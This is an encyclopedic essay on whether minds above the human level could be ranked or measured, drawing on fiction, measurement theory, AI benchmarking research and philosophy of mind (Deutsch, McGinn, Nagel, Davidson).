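# Measuring intelligence above the human level

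## What an intelligence scale is and where human examples end

An intelligence scale is a rule for ranking minds by intellectual ability, usually by giving each one a number. Psychologists built the best-known scales, the ones behind IQ scores, by testing people. Other researchers have compared animals with one another, or machines with people. All these researchers could examine whatever they ranked and check the ranking against minds they already knew something about. But people also speak of minds one, two or six levels above ours. A level is a position on an intelligence scale, whether or not the distances between positions mean anything. The part of a scale on which some humans succeed is its human range, and human cases can check the scale only there. The problem of measuring intelligence above the human level is whether anyone could assign a level to a mind above that range, or even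 tell which of two such minds ranks higher.

### Levels that nobody below can understand

The most detailed scales of this sort are fictional. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a military supercomputer named Golem XIV lectures humans on the minds above its own. Golem puts the human brain at zero, so animals have negative values. It explains that a human brain, if strengthened, would reach an IQ of two hundred, three hundred, then four hundred before entering a "zone of silence", where its old functions fail and it can keep growing only if it is fundamentally rebuilt. A mind that gets through the zone differs from its earlier self about as much as a person differs from a lemur. Golem has crossed one such zone. Another machine, Honest Annie, has crossed two, and humans hear nothing from her. A Golem of genius would no longer be a Golem, while the step from an average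 person to Einstein is very small on this scale.

Lem also saw the measurement problem. The tasks that would show how far a mind has grown are, in Golem's words, "solvable only from the top down, and never upward from below". A mind can describe itself only with the means of its own level, so it cannot design the test for the next level up.

Orion's Arm, a science-fiction world with many contributing authors, has a numbered intelligence scale. Its entry *Singularity Levels* runs from ordinary minds, below level one, to godlike ones at level six. Minds can build crude wormholes at level three, reactionless space drives at level four, and artificial universes at level five. According to a companion entry, *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011), there are at least six levels, each incomprehensible to the beings below it. A second companion, *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, adds speeds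 of thought, from thousands of times the human rate at level one to trillions at level four. In that entry, minds at level one and above have a reliable formal test of whether another being has a roughly human kind of mind, but nobody below level one can understand their explanation of it. It is hard for a being's peers to tell whether it has reached level one, but fairly easy for its superiors.

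In both fictions, the examiner (whoever sets and marks a test) stands above the examinee (whoever takes it). This fails for the highest mind, which has nobody above it to mark its test. In the world of Orion's Arm, therefore, no lower being knows the exact level of a mind at level four or beyond, nobody can validate a measurement of it, and people take much of what they believe about levels on faith from higher minds. None of this is evidence about real minds, but it is useful because it addresses how anyone would know what level a mind is on, a question people skip when they talk casually about levels.

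In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use. As a scale, his definition has only one threshold, which separates machines that far surpass every human from everything else. It doesn't specify how far a machine must surpass humans. It also compares machines only with humans, and gives no way to rank two machines that both pass the threshold.

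Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, a magazine article on alien minds, tried to do without the human altogether. His Sentience Quotient, or SQ, depends only on how much information a brain processes and how much the brain weighs:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the processing rate in bits per second and M is the mass in kilograms. Mass lowers the score because signal delays and waste heat are worse in a heavier brain. Freitas set the bottom of the scale at −70 by imagining a single neuron with the mass of the universe, 10⁵² kg, that takes the age of the universe, 10¹⁸ seconds, to process one bit. He set the top at +50, using a limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram that Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and processes one to three thousand bits per second, which gives people an SQ of +13. The Cray I supercomputer scores about +9, a Venus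 flytrap +1, and a hypothetical brain of superconducting switches +23.

The appeal of this measure is that it could score a mind at +40 in the same way as a flytrap, without anyone having to understand that mind's thoughts. But on Freitas's own figures, honeybees and microscopic rotifers have roughly the same SQ as humans. He also concedes that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid, since the quotient only limits what a brain might achieve. He suggests that two minds more than about ten points apart could have nothing meaningful to say to each other. That may be true, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee communication, since people and honeybees are only a few points apart and can barely communicate.

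### What a ranking needs

Before anyone can assign a number to intelligence, somebody must be able to compare two minds by giving a test, running a contest, or inspecting a record. In the two fictional worlds, only a higher mind can make that comparison, so everybody else has to rely on hearsay.

The comparison also has to cover every pair. If a method can't compare a program that only plays chess with a translator who never learned the game, it produces several partial rankings instead of a single order. Finally, the comparison has to be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Rock, paper, scissors has a winner for every pair of different moves but yields no ranking, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The same can happen with three chess players if, because of their styles, A tends to beat B, B tends to beat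 C, and C tends to beat A.

Lem's ladder has trouble ranking some pairs of minds, because there are two ways through the first zone of silence and at least three ways to settle beyond the second. Golem XIII, a sister machine, took the harder route through the first, rose higher than Golem XIV for a while, and then got stuck and disintegrated. Golem XIV admits that the picture begins to look like the tree of evolution. Two minds on different branches may have passed the same number of zones and have little else in common. The Orion's Arm scale has a similar problem. In 2024 a contributor added to Boese's entry that two minds spread over millions of stars might differ so much in structure that the six-level system could not usefully class them together.

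### What the numbers mean

Even if the comparisons work, we still need to determine how much the resulting numbers mean. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what one can validly do with their numbers, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists examples of each type.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. The usual example is the hardness of minerals. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number, but the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how much harder it is. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Ratios still have no meaning, as the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* illustrates with the weather. A day at 90 degrees Fahrenheit looks twice as warm as a day at 45, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2, which would make it more than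 four times as warm. The ratio changes because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. The larger size of a Celsius degree would not change it.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much of a quantity as another. Length and temperature in kelvins are both measured on ratio scales. The idea goes back at least to Euclid. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that for him one line measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first. It is not obvious what the equivalent comparison would be for minds. Money also has a true zero, and Good used it, not very seriously, to estimate his ultraintelligent machine's worth, though not its intelligence. Somebody had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good proposed a "megakeynes" for the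 machine, a million times as much, but was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

Talk of minds "six levels above us" requires only an ordinal scale, but writers who invent levels usually want more than a ranking. In Orion's Arm, level two stands to level one as level one stands to ordinary thought, which implies that the steps are equal in some sense, and there are fractional levels such as 1.1 and 1.2. The zero on Lem's Golem scale is arbitrary, like zero Celsius. He could have put it at the chimpanzee, so a score of two does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of one. The Sentience Quotient does better than either because it is a sound interval scale. Measuring brain mass in grams instead of kilograms lowers every SQ by three points but leaves the differences between them unchanged. A ten-point difference always means ten billion times as many bits per second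 per kilogram, though how that relates to intelligence is a separate question.

Scores also differ in what they refer to. A norm-referenced score gives a rank within a reference population. An IQ of 130, for example, puts a person above about 98 in every 100 people of the same age. An IQ of 400, which Golem mentions in passing, would be a rank far above everyone in the population. A criterion-referenced score shows which tasks an examinee can do, regardless of who else can do them. A driving test is an everyday example, and the wormholes and space drives of Orion's Arm are another. Criterion-referenced scores can extend beyond human ability, because building a working wormhole would count even if no person could do it. But placing wormholes on level three and reactionless drives on level four requires knowing which tasks are hard for minds we have never encountered.

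Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its makers claim it measures. For example, Good wrote that a chess machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster by using an opening trap stored in its memory, and he called this a "hollow victory". The win is genuine, but it isn't good evidence of chess skill. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. That gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so memorised openings lose nearly all their use while the general principles of chess stay the same.

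The remedy depends on having a second source of evidence about intelligence. Good knew enough chess to tell a memorised trap from skilful play, and other people could check his judgment against players whose strength they knew from elsewhere. Such evidence is nearly always available within the human range. Freitas could compute a Sentience Quotient for any brain in the universe, but he had no comparable evidence to check the values against. The scale does poorly on the nearest thing to a check, the comparison of people with honeybees.

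### Three ways to be beyond comprehension

When Lem or Orion's Arm describes a mind as beyond human comprehension, this can mean three things. People may be unable to follow how the mind works. They may be unable to follow its answer, so that even with the proof or plan in front of them, they cannot see what it means or why anyone would propose it. Or they may be unable to tell whether the mind succeeded. The first does not imply the third, because people may be able to judge what a mind achieves without understanding how it works.

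A pocket calculator is a counterexample to that inference. Few people who own one could explain how it finds a square root. But if it gives 89 as the square root of 7,921, anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer by working out 89 times 89 on paper, and so can be sure of the result without knowing the calculator's method.

Chess illustrates the same point with something closer to thought. Good observed that ideas which take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a chess program might seem imaginative to many onlookers "and even to the programmer". This kind of opacity depends on the observer. But the programmer can still see who won, and so can a beginner who knows only the rules, because recognising checkmate takes far less skill than achieving it. Spectators can also recognise a win without understanding the moves that led to it, since a program may play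 a move whose purpose none of them can explain and deliver checkmate thirty moves later.

Even fictional superminds have effects that humans can observe. Honest Annie keeps running after her keepers cut off her electricity. Golem says she releases nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. No human in the story understands how, but they know that she draws no current. In Orion's Arm, too, ordinary scientists can observe some of what the higher minds can do.

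We can also understand how an answer was produced without being able to tell whether it is right. For example, anyone can follow the method of extending a straight line through the last fifty years of sea-level readings to 2100, and anyone can understand the resulting prediction, but nobody can yet say whether it is correct. Calculators and chess programs are favorable cases because checking their results takes much less effort than the work itself. Many intellectual activities, such as advising on how to run an economy, have no such check, and Good's definition covers all of them. The calculator and chess examples therefore show only that we can sometimes judge a system's success without understanding how it works.

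A general proof that humans can never tell whether a machine is intelligent might draw on Rice's theorem, which says that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021, from the theory of computability, that no procedure can guarantee control of an arbitrary intelligent machine. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) examined whether Rice's theorem applies to traits such as being intelligent. Its definition of intelligence is modelled on Good's but less demanding, since the machine need only be on a par with humans in many, if not all, intellectual activities. Fox found that the theorem does not apply in general, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent is not necessarily a logical impossibility. This removes one reason to think the question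 can't be answered, but it doesn't provide a test. The result also concerns mathematical proof from a description of the machine, which Fox calls a tremendously high bar, whereas a beginner can watch a chess program win without reading its code.

Of the three failures, opaque workings seem the least likely to make a level meaningless, since by that standard a calculator could have no arithmetic score for anyone who doesn't know how it works. A baffling answer is harder to dismiss, though the chess spectators manage well enough without understanding the move. If a level becomes meaningless when people can't tell whether a mind succeeded, then much depends on how often they can recognise success at things they couldn't have done themselves. Even if they recognised many such successes, they would still need evidence that these form a scale of intelligence, and that evidence would no longer include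 any human cases.

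## The case that levels above us cannot be checked

Sceptics about higher levels can accept that minds far above ours are possible, and even that people may build some, but they deny that anyone at our level could find out which level such a mind is on. Their argument starts from the fact that someone has to write a test's questions and mark the answers, and people have nearly always done both.

### Ties above the examiner

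Suppose a mathematician spends a year writing an exam of fifty questions, the hardest she can set and mark. Under exam conditions she would solve about thirty of them herself. Two machines each answer all fifty correctly. She can be confident that both are better than she is at this sort of mathematics, but she can't tell which of the two is better. One may have barely solved the last problem while the other solved it easily. To rank them by a test, she needs at least one question on which they differ, and she has no harder questions to give them.

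The ceiling argument is that an examiner can recognize a mind above her own level but cannot tell whether it is one level up or six. She could time two machines above her level, but that would only compare their speed on problems both can solve. The slower one might still be able to solve a problem that the faster one never could.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes the same point about present-day systems. Two systems that score 99% on a test may differ in capability if the test can't separate high performers. Burden would rather estimate the capability itself, for example by finding the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Mazes suit this approach because an examiner can always build a bigger one and anyone can check whether a path leads out. A sceptic will reply that few intellectual tasks can be made harder so easily, and that results on larger mazes only measure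 the ability to solve mazes.

Something like the ceiling already appears when search engines are evaluated. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges* (2026) compared several automatic methods of judging whether search results are relevant, and all of them ranked the best systems less reliably than they ranked the full set. This is weak evidence for the sceptic, since the best systems may be closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

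### A key with five mistakes

Two minds that both reach a test's maximum score tie, even if one is more intelligent. Mistakes in the answer key can also make the less intelligent of two minds score higher.

If the experts who wrote the answer key to a 100-item test unknowingly got five items wrong, a perfect solver would score 95, because its correct answers to those five would be marked wrong. A system that gave the experts' answer to every item, including the mistakes, would score 100. A system that repeated the five mistakes and missed four other items would score 96, still higher than the perfect solver.

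| System | Items truly right | Score on the faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100 | 95 |
| Copies the experts throughout | 95 | 100 |
| Copies the five mistakes, misses four other items | 91 | 96 |

If the copying system learned the truth about the five items one at a time, its score would fall from 100 to 95, and anyone watching the scores would conclude that it was getting worse.

The same key works well enough on weaker systems. Its five mistakes can lower one system's score by at most five points and raise another's by at most five, so a system that truly leads by more than ten items always scores higher. But the experts are right on 95 items, so any system above them is right on 96 to 100. Such systems differ by at most four items, and the key's mistakes can hide or reverse a difference that small.

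A faulty answer key can still provide some information. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) studied tasks in which people or machines sort examples into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Nobody can observe true accuracy on these tasks, so their method uses agreement with human labels to set an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the machine's.

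The cap comes from how often people agree with one another. If two annotators (the people who label the examples) are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the examples, so they must agree at least that often. Running this backwards gives

average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of annotators)

provided that one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. In a large group whose members agree with each other 81% of the time, the average member can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. The floor is the machine's rate of agreement with the combined human label, usually a majority vote. If the machine matches that label on 93% of the examples, then, leaving sampling error aside, it is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows the true labels. Xu and colleagues applied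 the method to models that classify sentiment or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Under their assumptions, a number of these models were superhuman with high probability.

So flawed human labels can show that a machine has passed the average annotator. But the floor holds only if, on the items where the human label is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. The copying system in the table breaks this condition. It agrees with the key on every item but is right on only 95, so its floor is higher than its real accuracy. Machines that learn from human answers could easily pick up human mistakes too. Even when the condition holds, either of two machines with floors of 93% and 95% could be the more accurate, because each one's accuracy may be anywhere above its floor.

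### Grandmasters, radiologists and doctors

David Manheim applies this worry to real fields in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. By "superhuman" he means far better than the top humans. He observes that researchers usually test medical systems against cases that human experts have already judged, and test scientific knowledge the same way. This works while the experts are better than the machine.

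To show how expert grading stops working, Manheim imagines that it is 1970 and somebody wants to measure the progress of chess programs. The early program Mac Hack VI plays decently but can't compete with grandmasters, so the evaluators ask grandmasters to grade each program's moves, or to check whether it finds the best move and avoids blunders. He thinks the resulting rankings would have roughly matched the programs' real strength for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have failed, because the moves that grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

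In this story, grandmasters grade the programs by their own opinions, so the grades stop measuring strength once the programs are good enough to be right where the grandmasters are wrong. Nobody could detect this from the grades alone, because the grades of an engine that had surpassed the grandmasters would level off or fall, just like those of an engine that had stopped improving.

Chess programs are instead ranked by their results against each other. Manheim adds that a grandmaster who only played against an engine couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than he was. We know from contests that for around a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess programs were not wildly better than the best people. Manheim is concerned about fields that have no such contests.

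Manheim's main example is medicine. Suppose a system finds cancer on a scan where no human can see any. The radiologists who wrote the answer key marked the patient as healthy, so the system loses a point for a correct diagnosis. If this happens often, the system scores "worse" than the humans because it finds cancers they miss. A year later, the patient may have a cancer that doctors can diagnose. Comparing their diagnosis with the system's would settle the matter, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to do so.

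Better treatment advice is harder to verify than better diagnosis. A system might recommend a drug that doctors believe the patient should not take, even though it would be safer and more effective than their own choice. Manheim expects the doctors to reject the advice, which would leave them unable to tell that the system was better. A missed cancer grows until somebody can see it, but there is no outcome to record if nobody takes the drug. To find out whether the system was right, researchers would have to run a trial of a treatment that experts think is harmful.

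Self-driving cars illustrate the ceiling. Manheim says they are already superhumanly safe, since they get into fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. He also doubts we could tell a car that avoids accidents caused by other drivers from one that doesn't.

The "always" in Manheim's title matters because he exempts competitive games, mathematics that people can check, and cases with a measurable outcome, such as accidents. He also accepts that developers can keep improving systems after they can no longer measure how much better the systems are. His argument is strongest where expert opinion is the only standard in use. But medicine shows that a field may rely on expert opinion even when a better standard is available, such as the cancers that appear a year later. In those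 cases, checking against the better standard is expensive but possible.

### When people can no longer set or mark the test

Manheim takes his cases one field at a time. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe what happens if the problem becomes general. They call it the post-comprehension regime: the situation in which current methods of testing no longer measure any significant improvement in the strongest language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In that regime, at least one of four conditions holds:

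1. People cannot reliably write questions that challenge the strongest systems.
2. There is no trustworthy answer key, because people cannot practically verify even an answer that a model proposes for it.
3. People cannot judge an answer as a whole.
4. Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or defective one.

Part of the case is that good questions will run short. A useful question must be too hard for the best systems, have a definite answer, and take a reasonable amount of work to write. As systems improve, only questions at the edge of human expertise will be hard enough, and few people can write those. FrontierMath, a collection of a few hundred research-level mathematics problems, reportedly took mathematicians months to write. Writers can make a problem longer or more complicated, but this often adds ambiguity faster than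 it adds difficulty.

The obvious reply to the second and third conditions is that people can use tools. Marro and colleagues answer that somebody still has to operate the tool correctly, interpret its output and trust it, and that long enough solutions will overwhelm that person. A better reply is that people can use proof-checking software, which verifies a mathematical argument step by step. Marro and colleagues rightly object that many tasks are hard to translate into a formal language, and that the formal statement may be wrong, in which case the software confirms a proof of the wrong claim. They also argue that if an AI writes formal proofs too long for people to inspect, we are forced to trust the AI we were trying to evaluate. That seems overstated, because a checker applies the same rules to every step whoever wrote the proof. People have to trust the checker and the formal statement,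 but they don't have to trust the AI.

The fourth condition matters most for levels. A problem may look difficult because it needs a new idea, its wording leaves something out, the person labelling it lacks background knowledge, or it has no solution. Telling these apart requires nearly solving the problem, so people who can build neither wormholes nor space drives would struggle to say which belongs on the higher level. A list of successes and failures doesn't settle it by itself.

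Since meeting one condition is enough to enter the regime, it could be fairly mild. If people ran out of new questions but could still mark answers, they could pose old unsolved problems. Marro and colleagues think people could still do some marking, and propose that models criticize each other's answers while people judge specific alleged errors.

### An IQ of 6,455

So far the difficulty has been obtaining a credible score. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 93), a book about machines that greatly surpass human thinkers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets this difficulty aside. He imagines that people have reliably measured a future machine's IQ at 6,455, and says they would still have no idea what the machine could do.

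An IQ score is informative because researchers have data connecting such scores with other things. People with an IQ of 130, for example, are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in mentally demanding jobs. No such data exist for an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom adds that we wouldn't even know whether the machine had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions very well and do little else.

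The same thing can go wrong at the bottom of a scale. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. The dog's zero and the machine's 6,455 could both be accurate counts of marks, but no one has evidence that either test measures in the dog or the machine what it measures in people.

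Bostrom thinks that such machines would probably be extremely powerful, and he prefers to describe them by what they can do, listing tasks such as strategic planning, hacking and technology research. In the terms of the previous section, he replaces a norm-referenced score with a criterion-referenced one. His remark is therefore a reason not to treat a very high score as a level of intelligence, but it leaves open how much people could learn by watching what a machine achieves.

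### Predicting the win without the moves

Some people think we could learn very little about a mind smarter than ours, because we can't predict what it will do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a recollection quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, he says the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

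The argument behind Campbell's letter is simple. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this to domains too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned the right moves knows what any perfect player can do, however brilliant. A reader of that entry objects that a person could find Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. They could, given an absurd amount of time, but they would be running the program by hand, and the principle concerns people who rely on their own chess.

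An examiner therefore can't write an answer key in advance by guessing how a better mind would answer, though she may still be able to predict some things. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is far too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, which is the ceiling argument again. In any given position, he would guess the same next move for either player. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a loss or a draw would prove him wrong. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on that win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will make while driving to the airport, but can be sure that they will get there.

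Arbital describes an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. In every position, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably strong for a reason you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief about who will win therefore can't consist only of beliefs about single moves.

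This refutes the claim that we can know nothing about a smarter mind, but it helps less with measurement. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport and can drive there. The belief about Kasparov rests on his past results, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand those results. We would have neither kind of knowledge about a mind whose aims we don't know, working in a field where nobody can tell success from failure.

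This sort of prediction doesn't identify high intelligence either. The same commenter points out that we can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will switch on, though the thermostat isn't highly intelligent. Unpredictability is no better a sign. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* mentions that a machine could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable to people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly.

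### What the argument has to assume

To show that nobody could check any level above ours, the sceptic needs three premises.

The argument assumes that humans write the tests. Tests have a ceiling because people can't write harder questions. If harder questions came from somewhere else, such as another machine or a procedure that makes bigger mazes, two minds that had tied might get different scores.

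Another premise is that marking needs understanding, so an examiner who can't follow an answer can't tell whether it is right. The faulty key is damaging because the examiners can correct it only with their own judgment. But the pocket calculator is a counterexample for square roots, and Manheim concedes that people can check some mathematics, and can check predictions of cancer against cancers that appear later. The sceptic has to argue that such cases are too few or too narrow to establish a level of intelligence. This premise also supports the one about tests, because if people can mark answers they could not have found, they can raise a test's ceiling by setting problems they can't solve.

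The remaining premise is that no other comparison is available once marked tests fail. This is false in chess, where we can rank programs by having them play each other. It is more plausible for advice on running an economy, because rival advisers can't replay the same decade with different policies.

All three premises may well hold in some fields, and in those fields the sceptic's conclusion follows. None of them holds in every field, so the argument doesn't show that superior minds can't be compared in general. Bostrom's difficulty would remain even if all three premises were false. Even if a machine beat every rival in every contest we could arrange, we would still need evidence of what else it could do.

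## Whether any mind is beyond human understanding

The sceptics ask whether a human examiner could check how intelligent a superior mind is. Their question builds on an older dispute about whether a mind could have thoughts that no human could ever understand, even with patient explanation. If such thoughts are possible, a mind above the human level might be different in kind from ours; otherwise, it would only have more of what people already have.

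### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no mind can be beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. He would count aliens and machines with this ability as people too, and concludes that "there can be only one type of person" (quoted in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter).

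Deutsch went through the argument, part of which concerns hardware, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch takes the human brain to be a universal computer, so with enough of both it can compute whatever another mind can. He accepts that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe. But he argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

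The astronomer Martin Rees once wrote that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch rejects this view, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He argues that if aliens had a special piece of brain for some concept beyond quantum mechanics, it could only be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so people could acquire the concept by building a device that computes the same signals and connecting it to a human brain.

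In the book, he also compares belief in an inexplicable part of reality to belief in the supernatural. This seems unfair to Rees, who only supposed that human brains might fail to explain something. Rees (2010) expects the beings who see the sun die to differ from us as much as we differ from insects. He thinks they might find string theory easy, but that mysteries we can't imagine would probably baffle them.

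If Deutsch is right, other minds can differ from ours only in speed, memory and what they know. Speed and memory are measured on ratio scales, so "six times as fast" would have an exact meaning. Deutsch could also defend Freitas's Sentience Quotient against the comparison with honeybees by saying that bees don't create explanations and that the quotient should compare only beings that do.

### From running a program to understanding it

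The argument's conclusion about what a person can understand rests on a premise about what a brain can compute. But somebody running Deep Blue's program by hand could find its moves without seeing why any of them was good.

Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes already have suitable hardware but don't create explanations, so the human ability to explain must come from the program. Universal hardware therefore can't establish that the program is universal too. Computer scientists can define what it means for a machine to run any program and prove that a given design does so, but nobody has a comparable definition of explanation from which to prove that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything.

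Deutsch thinks the ability to explain has no intermediate degrees. His book describes "jumps to universality", where a small change turns a limited system into one that can do everything of its kind. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits can express any number if each digit's value depends on its position. Patel suggested that a cat may have a limited version of our creativity, since it can work out that jumping from a countertop onto a door handle will open the door, and that humans might then have a higher limit of their own. Deutsch answered that the cat is using a very sophisticated genetic program for coping with surroundings it has never seen, not creativity. Even if he is right about cats, it doesn't follow that no mind could exceed ours.

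Patel also asked whether people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. About a fifth of Americans or slightly more were at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said that, apart from people with brain defects, they could if they learned enough of the surrounding culture. When Patel cited the similar IQs of identical twins raised apart, Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might respond to some trait nobody had identified. An unidentified trait could explain almost any result, so this reply makes his theory hard to test. If he is right that IQ mostly reflects knowledge and interests, extending the scale upwards wouldn't measure a greater capacity to understand.

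*david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, includes the objections that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory and that people can't wipe and reload their brains. If a theory needs more memory than a brain has, that brain can't hold it in mind, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Deutsch would add memory, but then "humans can understand everything" is a claim about what humans could become, and an examiner marking a test now is still limited by her current brain.

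### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defends the opposite view. McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. He calls a problem relatively closed if some other sort of mind could solve it, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could.

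McGinn's example for humans is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it and argues that we can't grasp that property through introspection or perception. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Perception of the brain reveals things laid out in space, and he can't imagine any spatial property that would remove the puzzle. New theoretical concepts don't help, because scientists introduce them to explain what they observe, and physical observations of a brain need only physical explanations. He adds that a full theory would cover bats, so to understand it we would have to understand what echolocation is like for a bat, which we can't do.

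More intelligence of the ordinary sort wouldn't help either. McGinn writes that our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail, as long as they formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. He suspects that the missing theory is simple. A mind that grasped it might be slower than ours and worse at algebra, so it wouldn't clearly belong on a higher level. Jerry Fodor, in the London Review of Books' *too hard for our kind of mind*, describes the position as saying that we are either not smart enough or smart in the wrong way, and adds that these may be the same thing. They are different on a scale of intelligence, because moving up the scale would help only a mind that isn't smart enough.

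In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu accepts that a problem could have a natural solution that humans can't find, but argues that the reasons McGinn gives for humans' failure to explain consciousness conflict with there being such a solution. If nothing physical that we could observe or infer would explain consciousness, it is harder to be confident that a natural property does. McGinn also reports that John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and it now looks as if Locke was wrong. These objections count more against consciousness as an example of a problem closed to human minds than against the definition of closure, since minds could still be closed to something else even if people explained consciousness.

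McGinn takes part of his framework from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. The distinction is relative to humans. Chomsky (chomsky.info, 2020) argues that if we belong to the organic world, the properties that give our minds their great scope should also limit which questions we can ask and answer. This makes limits likely but doesn't establish where they are. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises the same worry about mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in human language and which may therefore share that language's limits.

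In another essay on chomsky.info, Chomsky discusses real features of the material world that we cannot conceive of. Newton's theory had bodies attracting each other across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd, and he spent the rest of his life looking for an alternative but never found one he could defend. But astronomers could use the theory to predict when a comet would return, and then check whether it did. Chomsky's mysteries can therefore have results that people can check, even if nobody can conceive of what produces them.

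### Truths beyond human concepts

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that there may be truths no human could conceive, without relying on any particular mystery. He asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could have a language that we could translate into part of ours, but they could never understand general relativity. The theory would still be true even if nobody cleverer existed to know it. Nagel thinks we may be in their position with respect to other truths.

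A review of the book in The New York Review of Books compares the position we may be in to that of a dog that can't understand calculus. Nagel's own comparison is better, because his imagined people can talk and theorize, and one of them could suspect that some truths were beyond his kind. He would be right, though he couldn't give an example. But this shows only that such truths are possible, and it isn't evidence that any mind knows them.

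Nagel might also accept Deutsch's brain additions without accepting his conclusion. If an addition let someone conceive of things we never could with our present faculties, Nagel wouldn't count that person as one of "us". The two could then agree about what the additions do and still disagree about whether humans can understand everything.

### A thinker nobody could interpret

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), the American philosopher Donald Davidson asks what could show that a being has concepts wholly different from ours. He treats two speakers as sharing a set of concepts if people can translate between their languages. A mind with entirely alien concepts would then speak a language we couldn't translate at all, and Davidson argues that we could have no grounds for calling it a language.

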